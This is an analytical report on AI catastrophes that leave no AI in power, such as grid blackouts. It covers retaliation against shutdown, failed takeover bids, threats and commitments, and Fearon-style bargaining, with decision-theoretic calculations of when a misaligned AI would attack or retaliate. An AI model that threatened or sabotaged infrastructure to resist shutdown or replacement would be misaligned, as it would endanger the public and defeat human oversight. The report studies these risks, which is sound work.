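# Catastrophes from which a misaligned AI gains nothing

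## What it means for an AI to cause a catastrophe and gain nothing

Most writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concerns systems that take power from people and keep it. In a smaller group of cases, an AI does enormous damage and no AI holds power afterwards. For example, an AI with access to grid-control software could disable the power grids of several continents. Water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries would stop, and millions of people would die over the following months. The AI's own data centres draw on the same grids, so they would also shut down once their backup generators ran out of fuel.

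That last step follows from how AI systems run today. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, points out that they need electricity from an outside grid, people to operate the power plants, and factories to replace worn-out parts. (A TAI is a transformative AI, one powerful enough to remake the economy.) The essay calls such an act a potential "murder-suicide". The description holds until an AI is self-sufficient, meaning it could keep its power supply, hardware and supply chains running without people.

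The blackout is an example of what this report calls destruction without gain, a catastrophe that an AI causes but that leaves no AI in control and does not further the AI's own survival or power. The blackout could have come about in several quite different ways, and we need a few definitions to tell them apart.

### Misaligned and merely mistaken

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes specifically from problems with an AI system's objectives. Suppose a trading system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it buys a share that it wrongly predicts will rise. This behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because the system was pursuing the objective its designer intended and the loss came from a false belief. Carlsmith compares this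 kind of mistake to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company.

The distinction between failures caused by a system's objectives and those caused by its beliefs is less clear than the example suggests, as Carlsmith concedes. Given that the trading system had its forecasts backwards, its designer would have been better off if it had been trying to lose money. In that strained sense, even this system was trying to do something unwanted. Carlsmith offers no rigorous test for telling the two kinds of failure apart and relies on the intuitive distinction.

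Other writers define misalignment by an AI's goals, whatever behaviour follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who define goals as misaligned if they are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad notes that this definition implies little about danger, because an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned.

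In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the AI knows. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, while in a mistake it does not know that its outputs will cause the harm. In their example of a mistake, which is a small version of the blackout, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out, unaware that the line needs maintenance.

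The two tests mostly agree, but they differ over risk-taking. Suppose a system sees a one-in-ten chance that an action will cause a cascading grid failure and goes ahead anyway. It knew about the risk, but not that the harm would happen. Carlsmith's test depends on whether the system's objectives or its beliefs were at fault. If it estimated the odds correctly but cared too little about the people who would lose power, the fault was in its objectives. If it had instead put the odds at one in a million, its beliefs would have been at fault.

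### Power-seeking, takeover and existential catastrophe

An AI can be misaligned without seeking power. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an AI is supposed to supply electricity to two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. People might die, but the AI does not break into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resist when engineers take the grid away from it. Either of those would be power-seeking, which means actively trying to gain or keep resources, influence or control that the AI's designers did not intend it to have. Under this definition, an AI that resists shutdown is seeking power even if it wants nothing new.

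Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will want the same means, such as survival and resources. Thorstad finds two claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of it. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals. The second, which needs its own argument, is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other things matter too. Carlsmith, who is far more sympathetic to the hypothesis, also treats it as an empirical claim that could fail for some systems. The hypothesis matters to the blackout case because an AI that values its survival as a means to other ends has a strong reason to leave the grid alone.

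A takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, prefers the phrase "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AIs with different aims could break away separately, keep fighting and trading with one another, and still end up holding all the power between them. Under either name, AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead, whereas the blackout kills a great many people without making any AI dominant.

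Carlsmith and Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, both use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide this into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, and distinguish all three from disasters that survivors can recover from. Under their scheme, millions of deaths do not make the blackout existential, and even billions might not if the survivors could rebuild. Ord's definition does not require a victor, but writers disagree about whether humanity can be disempowered if nobody else acquires the power it loses.

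### Sorting by intention and by gain

Existing taxonomies of AI catastrophe mostly sort by who or what is responsible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates harms that people bring about with AI, harms from the AI's own behaviour, and harms that emerge from the interaction of many systems. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify events that kill all or nearly all humans first by whether someone intended to kill, and then by whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. This order is sensible for planning prevention, but it puts an AI that kills everyone in order to rule in the same category as one that is destroyed along with everyone it kills.

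These cases differ in whether the AI meant the harm and whether it could expect to be better off. Here "better off" must mean only having more power or a longer existence. Any agent that acts deliberately expects to achieve something, so under a broader definition every deliberate catastrophe would involve a gain.

Whether an AI intends a catastrophe and whether it gains from it are separate questions. In one scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, robots come to dominate the economy and cover farmland with solar panels because panels pay better than crops, and most of humanity starves. The robots prosper, though no one set out to exterminate people. The blackout is mostly the reverse, in that the harm is intended but the AI gains nothing.

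| Case | Did the AI mean the harm? | Could it expect more power or a longer existence? | How the grids come to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes, as a means | Yes | The AI has secured its own electricity and cuts off everyone who might resist it |
| Retaliation | Yes | Not from carrying it out | Engineers are about to shut the AI down for good, and it wrecks the grids first |
| Survival-indifferent goal | Yes, as an end or a means | No, and the goal does not need it | The AI aims to end some industry permanently, and the industry cannot run without electricity |
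| Recklessness | No, but it foresaw the risk | Not from the disaster | The AI pushes through a risky software change to meet a target and accepts the odds |
| Plain error | No | Not from the disaster | The AI overloads lines that it believes to be sound |

Retaliation needs the qualification in its table row. A threat to black out continents unless people leave the AI running might well keep it running, so making the threat is ordinary power-seeking. Once nothing can prevent the shutdown, carrying out the threat doesn't keep the AI running any longer. Destroying what an opponent values at that point is a scorched-earth response, named after the military practice of burning territory before retreating.

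A goal is survival-indifferent if it can be achieved equally well whether or not the AI pursuing it survives. The AI in that row achieves its goal, so it gains nothing only in the narrow sense. Someone who finds that sense artificial could fairly say that the AI succeeded and happened to be destroyed in the process.

In the last two rows, the disaster is a side effect. A reckless AI might have gained a lot if the software change had gone well, but it stood to gain nothing from the grids failing. Plain error differs from the other cases because, by Carlsmith's definition, it need not involve misalignment at all. It is included because it can cause the same blackout, and an outsider might not be able to tell it from the others. Sienicki and Sienicki note more generally that catastrophic behaviour does not imply a malevolent intention.

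### Bids for power that fail

Ruined grids and dead data centres could also be what remains of a takeover that went wrong. Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it do so. The essay also assumes that the AI sees some realistic chance of success. A later essay by Carlsmith sets the choice out as a comparison between the AI's best rogue option, which may succeed or fail, and its best option that involves no rogue behaviour. If the AI weighs these roughly by expected value, it makes the attempt when

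*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*,

where *p* is its estimated chance of success, *S* and *F* are the values it puts on succeeding and failing, and *B* is the value of behaving itself. Suppose that *S* is 100, *F* is −20 and *B* is 10. The attempt then pays whenever *p* is above one quarter. An AI that goes ahead at 30% expects to lose seven times in ten, and some of those losses could look from the outside just like the blackout.

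An AI that fails at a takeover was trying to gain something, whereas nothing in the retaliating AI's plan could have led to power or survival. A failed takeover therefore counts as destruction without gain only when the destruction served no purpose in the attempt. If the AI cut the electricity to stop armies from coordinating against it, the blackout was part of its attempt to take control, and the case belongs with takeover however badly it ended. If the attempt had already collapsed when the AI cut the electricity, the blackout was destruction without gain, and a single system could cause both kinds of blackout within a week.

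Some cases are hard to classify. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* imagines someone who can seize a flourishing kingdom only by bombing it into a nuclear wasteland. An AI that survives to rule over wreckage has gained something, so "takeover" is still the right word, though the label matters less as the prize shrinks. Another AI might cut the electricity grids because it wrongly believes that its data centres have their own supply. It was seeking control, but cutting the grids could never have given it any. The framework excludes such systems by assuming that an AI judges its chances reasonably well. These cases are probably best classed as errors, since a correct belief would have stopped the AI from acting.

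### Destruction that people order

If a terrorist group tells an AI to black out several continents and the AI obeys, no AI ends up in control and the AI gains nothing. But this is human misuse, which Shah and colleagues define as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The motive and any hoped-for gain are the group's. Some of the scenarios in Critch and Tsimerman are also misuse, although they otherwise closely resemble retaliation. In one, the people running a robotics company in armed conflict with governments decide to release lethal pathogens and hold back a vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

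Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" only when neither its user nor its designer intended the power-seeking in question. The same condition works for destruction. If either of them wanted the grids to fail, the case is one of human violence carried out with an AI. Some cases will involve both human and AI intent. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and an AI trying to wreck infrastructure could recruit help in the same way.

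Policy discussions use a coarser division. Hadshar reports that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit had two headings, misuse and loss of control. An AI that retaliates and is destroyed has to go under loss of control, although neither the AI nor anyone else gains the control that people lost.

### Where the disagreements lie

People who accept all of these distinctions can still disagree about whether destruction without gain deserves much attention. The dispute over motive is about why a capable AI would ever choose it. Carlsmith, for one, regards power-seeking as the main danger because other kinds of harm are easier to contain. Scale is a separate question, since an AI might have a motive without the means, or the means without a motive. A team at the policy institute RAND, one of whose members described the work in Scientific American, left out motive and asked only whether an AI could kill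 every human.

People disagree about whether a ruined world with no one in control counts as human disempowerment. The answer affects risk estimates, because a forecast that counts only disempowerment by power-seeking AIs excludes the blackout by definition. How much probability to add for such cases depends on the answers about motive and scale, and on whether the total already includes some of them under another name.

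## The case that destruction without gain is unlikely or containable

There are two main arguments for worrying less about catastrophes like the blackout than about takeovers. Carlsmith argues that an AI that isn't seeking power can do only so much harm before people stop it. The other argument is about motive, and its fullest version is in the AI Impacts essay by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, who argues that an AI that kills the people who run its power plants will stop running soon afterwards. It is possible to accept either argument and reject the other.

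### Damage that does not fight back

Carlsmith compares power-seeking AI with nuclear accidents. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread, and it has no intelligence to use against the people cleaning it up. Carlsmith calls this sort of damage passive and puts plane crashes in the same class. An AI that seeks power against people's wishes would work to defeat their efforts to stop it. If it is capable enough, or if enough such AIs appear, people might never regain control.

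An AI that misbehaves without seeking power is much more like the contamination. Carlsmith argues that the power it already has limits the harm it can do, since by definition it doesn't seek more, and that it won't try to keep that power when people move to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

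Carlsmith's grid AI, described in the first section, supplies town A but not town B in certain storms. If this happens on a January night and town B loses its heating, people may die. But residents start phoning within minutes, the operators can see which lines are dead, and the AI lets them switch to manual control. The total harm is roughly the harm per hour multiplied by the number of hours until someone takes over. The AI's limited reach keeps the harm per hour down, and operators can take over sooner because it doesn't resist.

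Carlsmith also considers a cleverer grid AI that plans strategically and understands that extra computing power would help it supply town A, yet never considers plans for getting any. In a variant, it considers such plans but rates them very poorly by its own criteria. Both systems would be misaligned without being much of a threat to humanity's future. Training might even produce systems like the first one, because it will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that trainers can observe. Carlsmith says this would be great news for safety, but has doubts. The AI's planning would have to consistently overlook something it is well placed to notice, and arranging that sounds to Carlsmith like "a delicate dance". If that's right, few highly capable planners will be passive in the way the argument needs.

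The claim is also comparative. Carlsmith thinks harm is easier to limit when it doesn't involve power-seeking, which doesn't rule out very large harm in such cases. In a footnote, Carlsmith considers focusing on "catastrophic" behaviour instead but finds the category too broad, partly because not all catastrophic behaviour scales up as power-seeking does.

Carlsmith's later work keeps the outline of the argument but changes the surrounding material. As Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he condensed the 2021 report into a book chapter less than half as long. Thorstad quotes the chapter's six premises and its definition of misaligned behaviour, and neither differs from the report's version in a way that matters here.

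Carlsmith makes the more important change in the later essay, which compares an AI's best rogue option with its best alternative, and admits there to leaving instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in earlier work. Predicting what an AI will do requires weighing everything in that comparison, including how much the AI minds what it would have to do along the way. Carlsmith therefore separates motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. The claim that an AI's existing power limits the harm it can do concerns its options, and it holds only while those options are poor.

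The same essay gives a reason to doubt that they will stay poor. Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligent AI to lead to some kind of "global vulnerability condition", in which people keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrict the AIs succeed. The definition is about losing control to AIs, but an AI that could seize a continent's infrastructure could presumably also wreck it, probably more easily. By then, "the power it already has" might be enough for a catastrophe.

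### One act that cannot be undone

Multiplying the harm per hour by the number of hours works for town B because the harm builds up gradually. Suppose instead that an AI runs the grids of several continents, and one night it sends commands that burn out equipment that factories need years to replace. Engineers take back the controls ten minutes later, and the AI doesn't resist. The AI is now fully contained, but the continents still have no power. Its willingness to be corrected made almost no difference, because the damage was done before anyone corrected it.

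If an AI does its damage in a single irreversible act, only the power it already had limits that damage. An AI that supplies two towns could harm at most those towns, but one that operators have put in charge of several continents could harm all of them, even if it never sought power.

Some kinds of damage also grow after the AI has stopped acting. Carlsmith notes that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical machines that copy themselves without limit) are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than fallout is, though they still lack agency and intelligence. But an AI could release one of them. If an AI working in a laboratory released an engineered virus and someone switched the AI off a minute later, the virus could keep spreading. The AI's existing power would have limited the harm only if we counted everything the virus went on to do as part of that power.

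Nielsen (2025) argues more broadly in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the raw power it will confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not a rogue AI escapes control. Nielsen thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Someone who relied on Carlsmith's nuclear comparison alone could make a similar mistake by checking whether an AI would fight for control but not what damage it could do in a few hours.

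Carlsmith could reasonably reply that most AIs won't start out with the means for an irreversible act on this scale. An AI that controls one regional grid and wants to black out several continents has to break into other grids first, so it can't stay passive. Even if the AI plans to lose everything the next day, breaking in is power-seeking under the definition in the first section, because the designers didn't intend it to have that access. People also have a chance to catch the AI while it prepares.

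I think this reply works, but it narrows the argument. Carlsmith's reassurance still applies to systems that cause harm through error or recklessness and have modest powers to begin with, but not to an AI that sets out to cause the damage. That AI has to hide and outmanoeuvre defenders for a while, just as an AI planning to rule would. Its task is easier in one respect, because it may need the controls for only a few minutes, unlike an AI planning to rule, which has to keep what it seizes.

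The safety of a passive AI depends heavily on how operators set up the system around it. If a separate AI runs each regional grid, and a person must approve any command that could damage equipment, a failure in one AI causes a brief outage in one region. If operators merge the grids under one AI to save money, the same failure could black out all the regions.

### Killing the people who keep it running

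Heninger asks why an AI able to cause such a disaster would want to. The argument starts from a 2022 claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger asks what would happen to the AI next.

Both sides can lose a conflict, so an AI would not necessarily win by making humans lose. Besides the power plants and spare parts described in the first section, AI systems depend on chips. According to Heninger, GPUs, the processors that most large AI models run on, last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps spread around the world and only a few key companies at each one. Much of the necessary knowledge is held only by engineers who learned it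 through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed these people would destroy the supply chain it needs to keep running.

Heninger agrees that a very capable AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but it couldn't be confident without trying. Until it had run a power grid and made chips, it would be staking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would greatly reduce the risk but not remove it, because most people already have such hands and still find it hard to learn a particular skill.

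Heninger argues that people would notice if an AI tested these skills first. An AI might be able to deceive its developers about its goals, but hiding a chip factory or a private electricity grid would be much harder. People might ask for such a test themselves, for instance by having an AI design von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Heninger considers this an obviously dangerous request.

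An AI could also keep the skilled workers alive and force or persuade them to work until it had learned what they know. Heninger thinks this is possible but difficult, because the AI would need all the relevant people, and they live in many countries and may have little in common politically. Persuading a small group that the AI had chosen itself would be easier. If the AI succeeded, the result would be a takeover, which is outside Heninger's argument because that argument covers only an AI that kills everyone before it can replace them.

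The last objection is that the AI might not care about dooming itself. Heninger replies that Yudkowsky's picture assumes an AI with long-term goals, and such an AI needs to survive to keep pursuing them. If the AI has no long-term goals, the argument from suicide fails, but there is also much less reason to expect the AI to kill everyone, because the pressure to grab resources comes from long-term goals too. Heninger acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI that did the same would be a problem worth considering, though it feels to Heninger like a smaller problem than AIs that kill to increase their power.

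That last reply seems to me only half right. It shows that an AI without long-term goals has little reason to kill people as a step towards power, though even this relies on instrumental convergence, whose stronger forms Thorstad disputes. But an AI could have other reasons to do something that kills people, and a short time horizon makes it less likely to worry about what its actions will do to its own power supply, as well as less likely to plan a takeover. Carlsmith's later essay mentions an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into more computers might help in principle, but there isn't enough time for it to be useful. The same AI also has no reason to care whether the electricity fails next week.

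### How much an AI would need in order to survive

A reader who replied to Heninger's essay accepted that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. The reader complained that the essay didn't help answer this because Heninger hadn't tried to imagine being the AI and wanting to solve the problem. The reader thought that doing so would have turned up partial solutions to many of the obstacles.

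If chips last five to seven years, an AI that wiped out humanity would have years before it needed new ones. Nobody else would be using the electricity or the stockpiles of fuel and spare parts, so the AI could shut down most of its data centres and keep a few going for much longer. It could therefore attack before it owned a chip factory, if it believed it could build one before its last chips failed.

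Stockpiles don't help an AI if a cooling pump breaks in the first week and nothing can repair it. They give the AI more time, but it can use that time only if it has machines that can do physical work.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, sets a stricter standard for self-sufficiency than the one in the first section. The AI systems must be able to keep increasing their numbers, as well as maintain themselves, with their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots. The lower standard matters more for Heninger's argument, because an AI could survive for years without being able to multiply. An AI that could keep itself running for ten years, and learn to make chips in the meantime, might think the risk worth taking.

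In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, also treats robots as the key requirement for an AI to kill everyone and rule afterwards. Nanotechnology, in the form of microscopic machines that copy themselves, would suit the AI best because it could build them quickly and in secret. Many people doubt that they are possible, so Turchin describes a route without them. The AI takes control of one country through people it controls, has robots build more robots there, and attacks the rest of the world only when it no longer needs anyone.

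The AI would be most exposed while building its robot economy, because other countries might notice and attack before it finished. Turchin thinks this economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, with hidden data centres that could survive retaliation. Chip factories would be the hardest part. Turchin suggests the building might take around a year but gives no calculation, and Heninger's points about unwritten knowledge are a reason to expect it to take longer.

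Turchin also says that an AI without robots could still kill everybody and itself. An AI needs robots only if it needs to win. Heninger could agree with this. The lack of robots gives an AI a reason to hold back only if it wants a future.

*The AI apocalypse myth* makes a cruder version of the dependence argument but adds a point that Heninger leaves out. It describes AIs and people as living in symbiosis, so that only a suicidal AI would attack. Such an AI would face all of humanity and also most other AIs, which would prefer to go on existing. Opposition from other AIs could matter a lot. They run on the same grids, so an AI that planned a blackout would threaten them too, and they might notice the plan sooner than people would.

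Several readers replied that this protection is temporary. One pointed out that Uber needed human drivers to make money and tried to develop driverless cars anyway. The same reader noted that the AIs would have much less reason to prevent a massacre if they all agreed they could survive without people. The author accepted that AIs will eventually stop needing people, but expected robotics to take a long time because all the working examples were in tightly controlled settings.

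The argument from dependence therefore holds only as long as AI systems need people. Heninger wrote in 2023 that they were nowhere close to self-sufficient, and people still run the power stations and chip factories today. AI's need for engineers' unwritten knowledge may end before its need for physical labour. AI has become far better since 2023 at work done on a computer, and a system that can plan its own experiments might need less apprenticeship than Heninger assumed, though it would still need people or robots to carry them out.

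### When waiting stops paying

Dependence on people gives an AI a reason to wait, and a small calculation shows when that reason runs out. Take an AI that wants something it can get only if it survives. It values getting this thing at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If it attacks now, it has a chance *q* of surviving the aftermath, and we'll assume that survival then gets it what it wants. If it waits, it has a chance *w* of getting what it wants. This is the comparison from the first section with *S* = 1, *F* = 0 and *B* = *w*, so the AI attacks when

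*q* > *w*.

As long as the AI depends on people, *q*, its chance of success if it attacks, is small. Suppose *q* is 0.02 and *w*, its chance of success if it waits, is 0.10. Waiting is five times as likely to succeed, so the AI waits. This doesn't require the AI to care about people or to have good prospects.

Now suppose the AI learns that its developers will replace it next month, and *w* falls to 0.01. The grids and the chip factories haven't changed, so *q* is still 0.02. Attacking would double the AI's chances, so it attacks, and 98 times in 100 it ruins both sides. The AI didn't want that outcome, but it made no error in choosing the slightly better of two very poor options.

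Because the AI has some hope of surviving and profiting, this meets the first section's definition of a bid for power that will probably fail. If *q* were zero, an attack could only be retaliation, which needs a different explanation.

The source of *w* also matters. A patient AI might be waiting for better robots. Suppose that in ten years an attack would succeed with probability 0.6, and that the AI has a one in six chance of still being in place by then with its intentions undiscovered. Then *w* is 0.10, the figure we started with. The replacement notice cuts the one in six to one in sixty, which lowers *w* to 0.01. The AI that held back in the first case was therefore still dangerous, because it was waiting until it could win. For an AI like this, Heninger's argument implies that mutual ruin is less likely now but that a takeover remains possible later.

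| Situation | *q* | *w* | What the AI does | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on people and expects to stay in use | 0.02 | 0.10 | Waits | No attack for now |
| Its developers will replace it next month | 0.02 | 0.01 | Attacks | Ruin for both sides |
| They will replace it with a system that shares its goals | 0.02 | 0.10 | Waits | No attack for now |
| Robots can run the whole supply chain | 0.60 | 0.10 | Attacks | Takeover |

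The third row is there because replacement doesn't always set back an AI's goals much. Carlsmith's 2021 report notes that an agent has reason to promote other agents with similar objectives, including later versions from the same training process. If the successor would pursue the same goal about as well, replacement hardly changes *w*. A rival AI about to seize control for different ends, however, could lower *w* as much as a replacement notice.

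The calculation is also very sensitive to the assumption that the AI values every failure at exactly 0. Suppose it slightly prefers being replaced in an intact world to being destroyed in a ruined one, and values the first at *r* and the second at 0. Waiting is then worth *w* + (1 − *w*)*r*. With *w* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.02, the AI attacks only if *r* is below about 0.0101, so a preference for an intact world worth just over one per cent of complete success would stop it.

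I find this fairly encouraging, because training doesn't have to give an AI near-perfect values to prevent this particular attack. But this holds only while *q* is tiny. At a *q* of 0.60, the same AI would need to value the intact world at nearly 0.6 before it held back. And an AI that hated being replaced more than ruin would attack even sooner than the simple rule predicts.

### Which AIs have a reason to hold back

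Heninger's argument applies to an AI whose goals require it, or something like it, to exist in the future. The AI must also have some chance of achieving those goals if it waits, since otherwise it has nothing to lose.

An AI's patience also affects whether it attacks. Suppose the AI values a result half as much for each year it has to wait. A one-in-ten chance of success in ten years is then worth about 0.0001 to it. If it could survive an attack and get what it wants within a year, the attack would be worth 0.01, about a hundred times as much. This AI would attack despite its long-term prospects because it barely values them.

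The AI must also understand its own position. If it believes that *q* is 0.20 when the true figure is 0.02, it attacks while *w* is still 0.10, and almost certainly destroys itself. Greater intelligence should make this mistake rarer. But understanding helps only if it guides what the AI does. Carlsmith points out in a later essay that a language model may be capable of planning without a plan driving its output. Such a model could explain why a blackout would shut it down and still carry out the steps that cause one.

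The argument from self-preservation doesn't cover AIs that have no reason to protect their own future, but containment covers some of them. An AI that doesn't plan far ahead is unlikely to hide from its operators or resist them, so if its powers are modest, they can probably stop it in time. Neither argument covers an AI that can plan well enough to get past defenders but has no reason to protect its own future, perhaps because it is about to lose that future or because its goal doesn't require one.

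AIs that would cause a disaster for no gain could be rare and still pose a risk. Suppose ten thousand AIs have enough access to cause one, and each independently has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being such an exception. The chance that at least one is an exception is about 63%. Copies of a single model wouldn't be independent, since whatever made one of them an exception would probably affect them all. The total risk might then be much lower, but a failure would involve thousands of systems at once.

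## Destruction as a threat and as a response to shutdown

Threatening to black out several continents might keep an AI running, as the first section noted, but carrying out the threat can't keep it running once shutdown is certain. Similarly, a parent who threatens to cancel the family holiday would lose the holiday too, and the children know it.

It is easy to explain why an AI would threaten a blackout, but much harder to explain why it would cause one after the threat had failed.

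### The last move

Suppose that conceding costs humans 10, perhaps because the AI keeps using computers they need and goes on doing things they dislike. Shutting it down costs them 0 if it does nothing and 100 if it retaliates. If they think it will retaliate with probability *p*, shutting it down costs them 100*p* on average. They should concede only if

100*p* > 10,

which means only if they think retaliation is more than 10% likely.

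To estimate *p*, people have to imagine the AI's position once they have refused to concede. Suppose it values staying in operation at 1 and being shut down at 0. After the refusal, it gets 0 whether or not it retaliates. Game theorists usually solve a game like this by working backwards from the last move, but here the AI's options at the last move are tied. It is therefore rational for an AI to always retaliate or to never retaliate, though people should concede to the first kind of AI and shut down the second.

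States rarely face a tie like this. A government that has lost a war still has citizens, cities and a surrender to negotiate, all of which would suffer if it fired its last missiles. A doomed AI may have nothing comparable to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that fines and criminal penalties can't deter an AI that already expects people to switch it off. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, make a similar point about military deterrence in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warning that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten".

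But a tie is also easy to break. Suppose the AI cares very slightly about what the world is like after its shutdown:

| How the AI rates an intact world without it | Its last move | What humans should do if they know this |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than a ruined one | Nothing | Shut it down |
| Exactly the same | Could be either | Concede only if *p* is above 10% |
| Slightly worse than a ruined one | Retaliates | Concede |

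An AI might prefer an intact world because it cares about people, because copies of it are still running elsewhere, or because some project of its own will continue. It might prefer a ruined one if its developers plan to give its computers to a successor with opposite aims. Retreating armies burned their own crops for a similar reason, to keep the enemy from eating them. An AI that wrecks the electrical grids to delay its successor gets something it wants, even though it gains no power and does not prolong its own existence.

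Humans won't usually know which kind of AI they face. If they believe that one in twenty such AIs would retaliate, their expected loss from shutting one down is 5, which is less than the loss of 10 from conceding. They are right to refuse, but one time in twenty the result is a blackout across the continents, even though nobody has made a mistake. If developers faced twenty of these stand-offs with unrelated AIs and refused every time, the chance of at least one blackout would be about 64%.

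The figure of 10 also depends on the AI making only one demand. If the developers expect to give in to the same demand five times, they lose 50 by conceding, and they should concede only if they think retaliation is more than 50% likely. A threat is therefore more likely to fail if the AI seems likely to repeat its demand.

### Deciding in advance

An AI can avoid the tie by deciding in advance what it will do. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it as a precedent for automating decisions to launch nuclear weapons. An adversary that believes such a system exists has a reason not to attack, but if it attacks anyway, the missiles launch whether or not anyone still wants them to.

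This matters because caring about the world is weaker protection before the threat than after it. Let *w* be the value the AI puts on the world staying intact, on the scale where its own survival is worth 1. Without a commitment, people shut it down and it gets *w*. With one, they concede with probability *c*, and it gets both things, worth 1 + *w*. Otherwise it gets nothing. Committing pays when

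*c*(1 + *w*) > *w*, or *c* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

If *w* is 0.25, the AI should commit to the threat whenever it thinks people are more than 20% likely to give in. If it cared about the world as much as its own survival, that likelihood would have to exceed 50%. Even with *w* at 0.25, the AI would never choose to retaliate after a refusal, because it would lose the 0.25 and gain nothing.

A commitment works only if the other side knows about it. Rendall and colleagues mention that very capable AI might help countries make binding commitments, which would be useful for both cooperation and coercion. An AI that could prove how it would behave might make such commitments itself. But if people discovered during testing that a system would retaliate, they could decline to put it in charge of anything. The commitment helps the AI only if people learn of it after the AI has the means to do harm, and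 announcing it then also gives them a chance to remove those means.

The commitment does not require a device or even a decision. If training happened to produce a system that always responds to shutdown by causing damage, that system would be committed in the relevant sense even if it had not worked out that doing so could benefit it.

### Why a bargain might fail

If a blackout would leave both sides worse off, they should be able to find a deal that both prefer. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon raised this puzzle about states, which go to war even though war destroys things they could have divided between them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2026) applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human-level power.

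In the model, two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Any division that gives both sides at least 0.4 is no worse for either than war, so the AI's share could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

A doomed AI has no chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0 to it. But humans would keep only 0.8 after a war they were certain to win, so they would do better to hand over anything up to 0.2 to avoid one. A side that cannot win can therefore still obtain concessions worth up to the damage it could do. This assumes that the AI would fight if refused, which is in doubt because it gets 0 in the last move whether or not it fights.

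Deals can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its own chance at 80% and humans put theirs at 50%, the AI will want at least 0.64 of what is at stake and humans at least 0.4, which adds up to more than the whole. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between AIs and people. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile. Both sides also have reasons to bluff.

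However, overconfidence about winning can't explain a war that both sides know will ruin them. If they agree that fighting would destroy more than half of the resources, both prefer some division of the resources to fighting, even when each is certain of victory. For the blackout to happen this way, somebody has to be wrong about something else, such as how much damage the AI could do or whether it would do it. Humans might put *p* at 2% when it is really 60%. The AI would like to correct them, but a bluffing AI would say the same things, so they may not be able to tell whether the threat is sincere.

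Deals can also fail because neither side can rely on the other to keep them. Goldstein calls one version of this a power shift. If AI systems are becoming more capable every year, people can't trust an AI to honour terms it accepted while it was weaker. Developers who think retaliation would do ten times as much damage next year as it would today have a reason to shut the AI down now, and an AI that expects this has a reason to act sooner.

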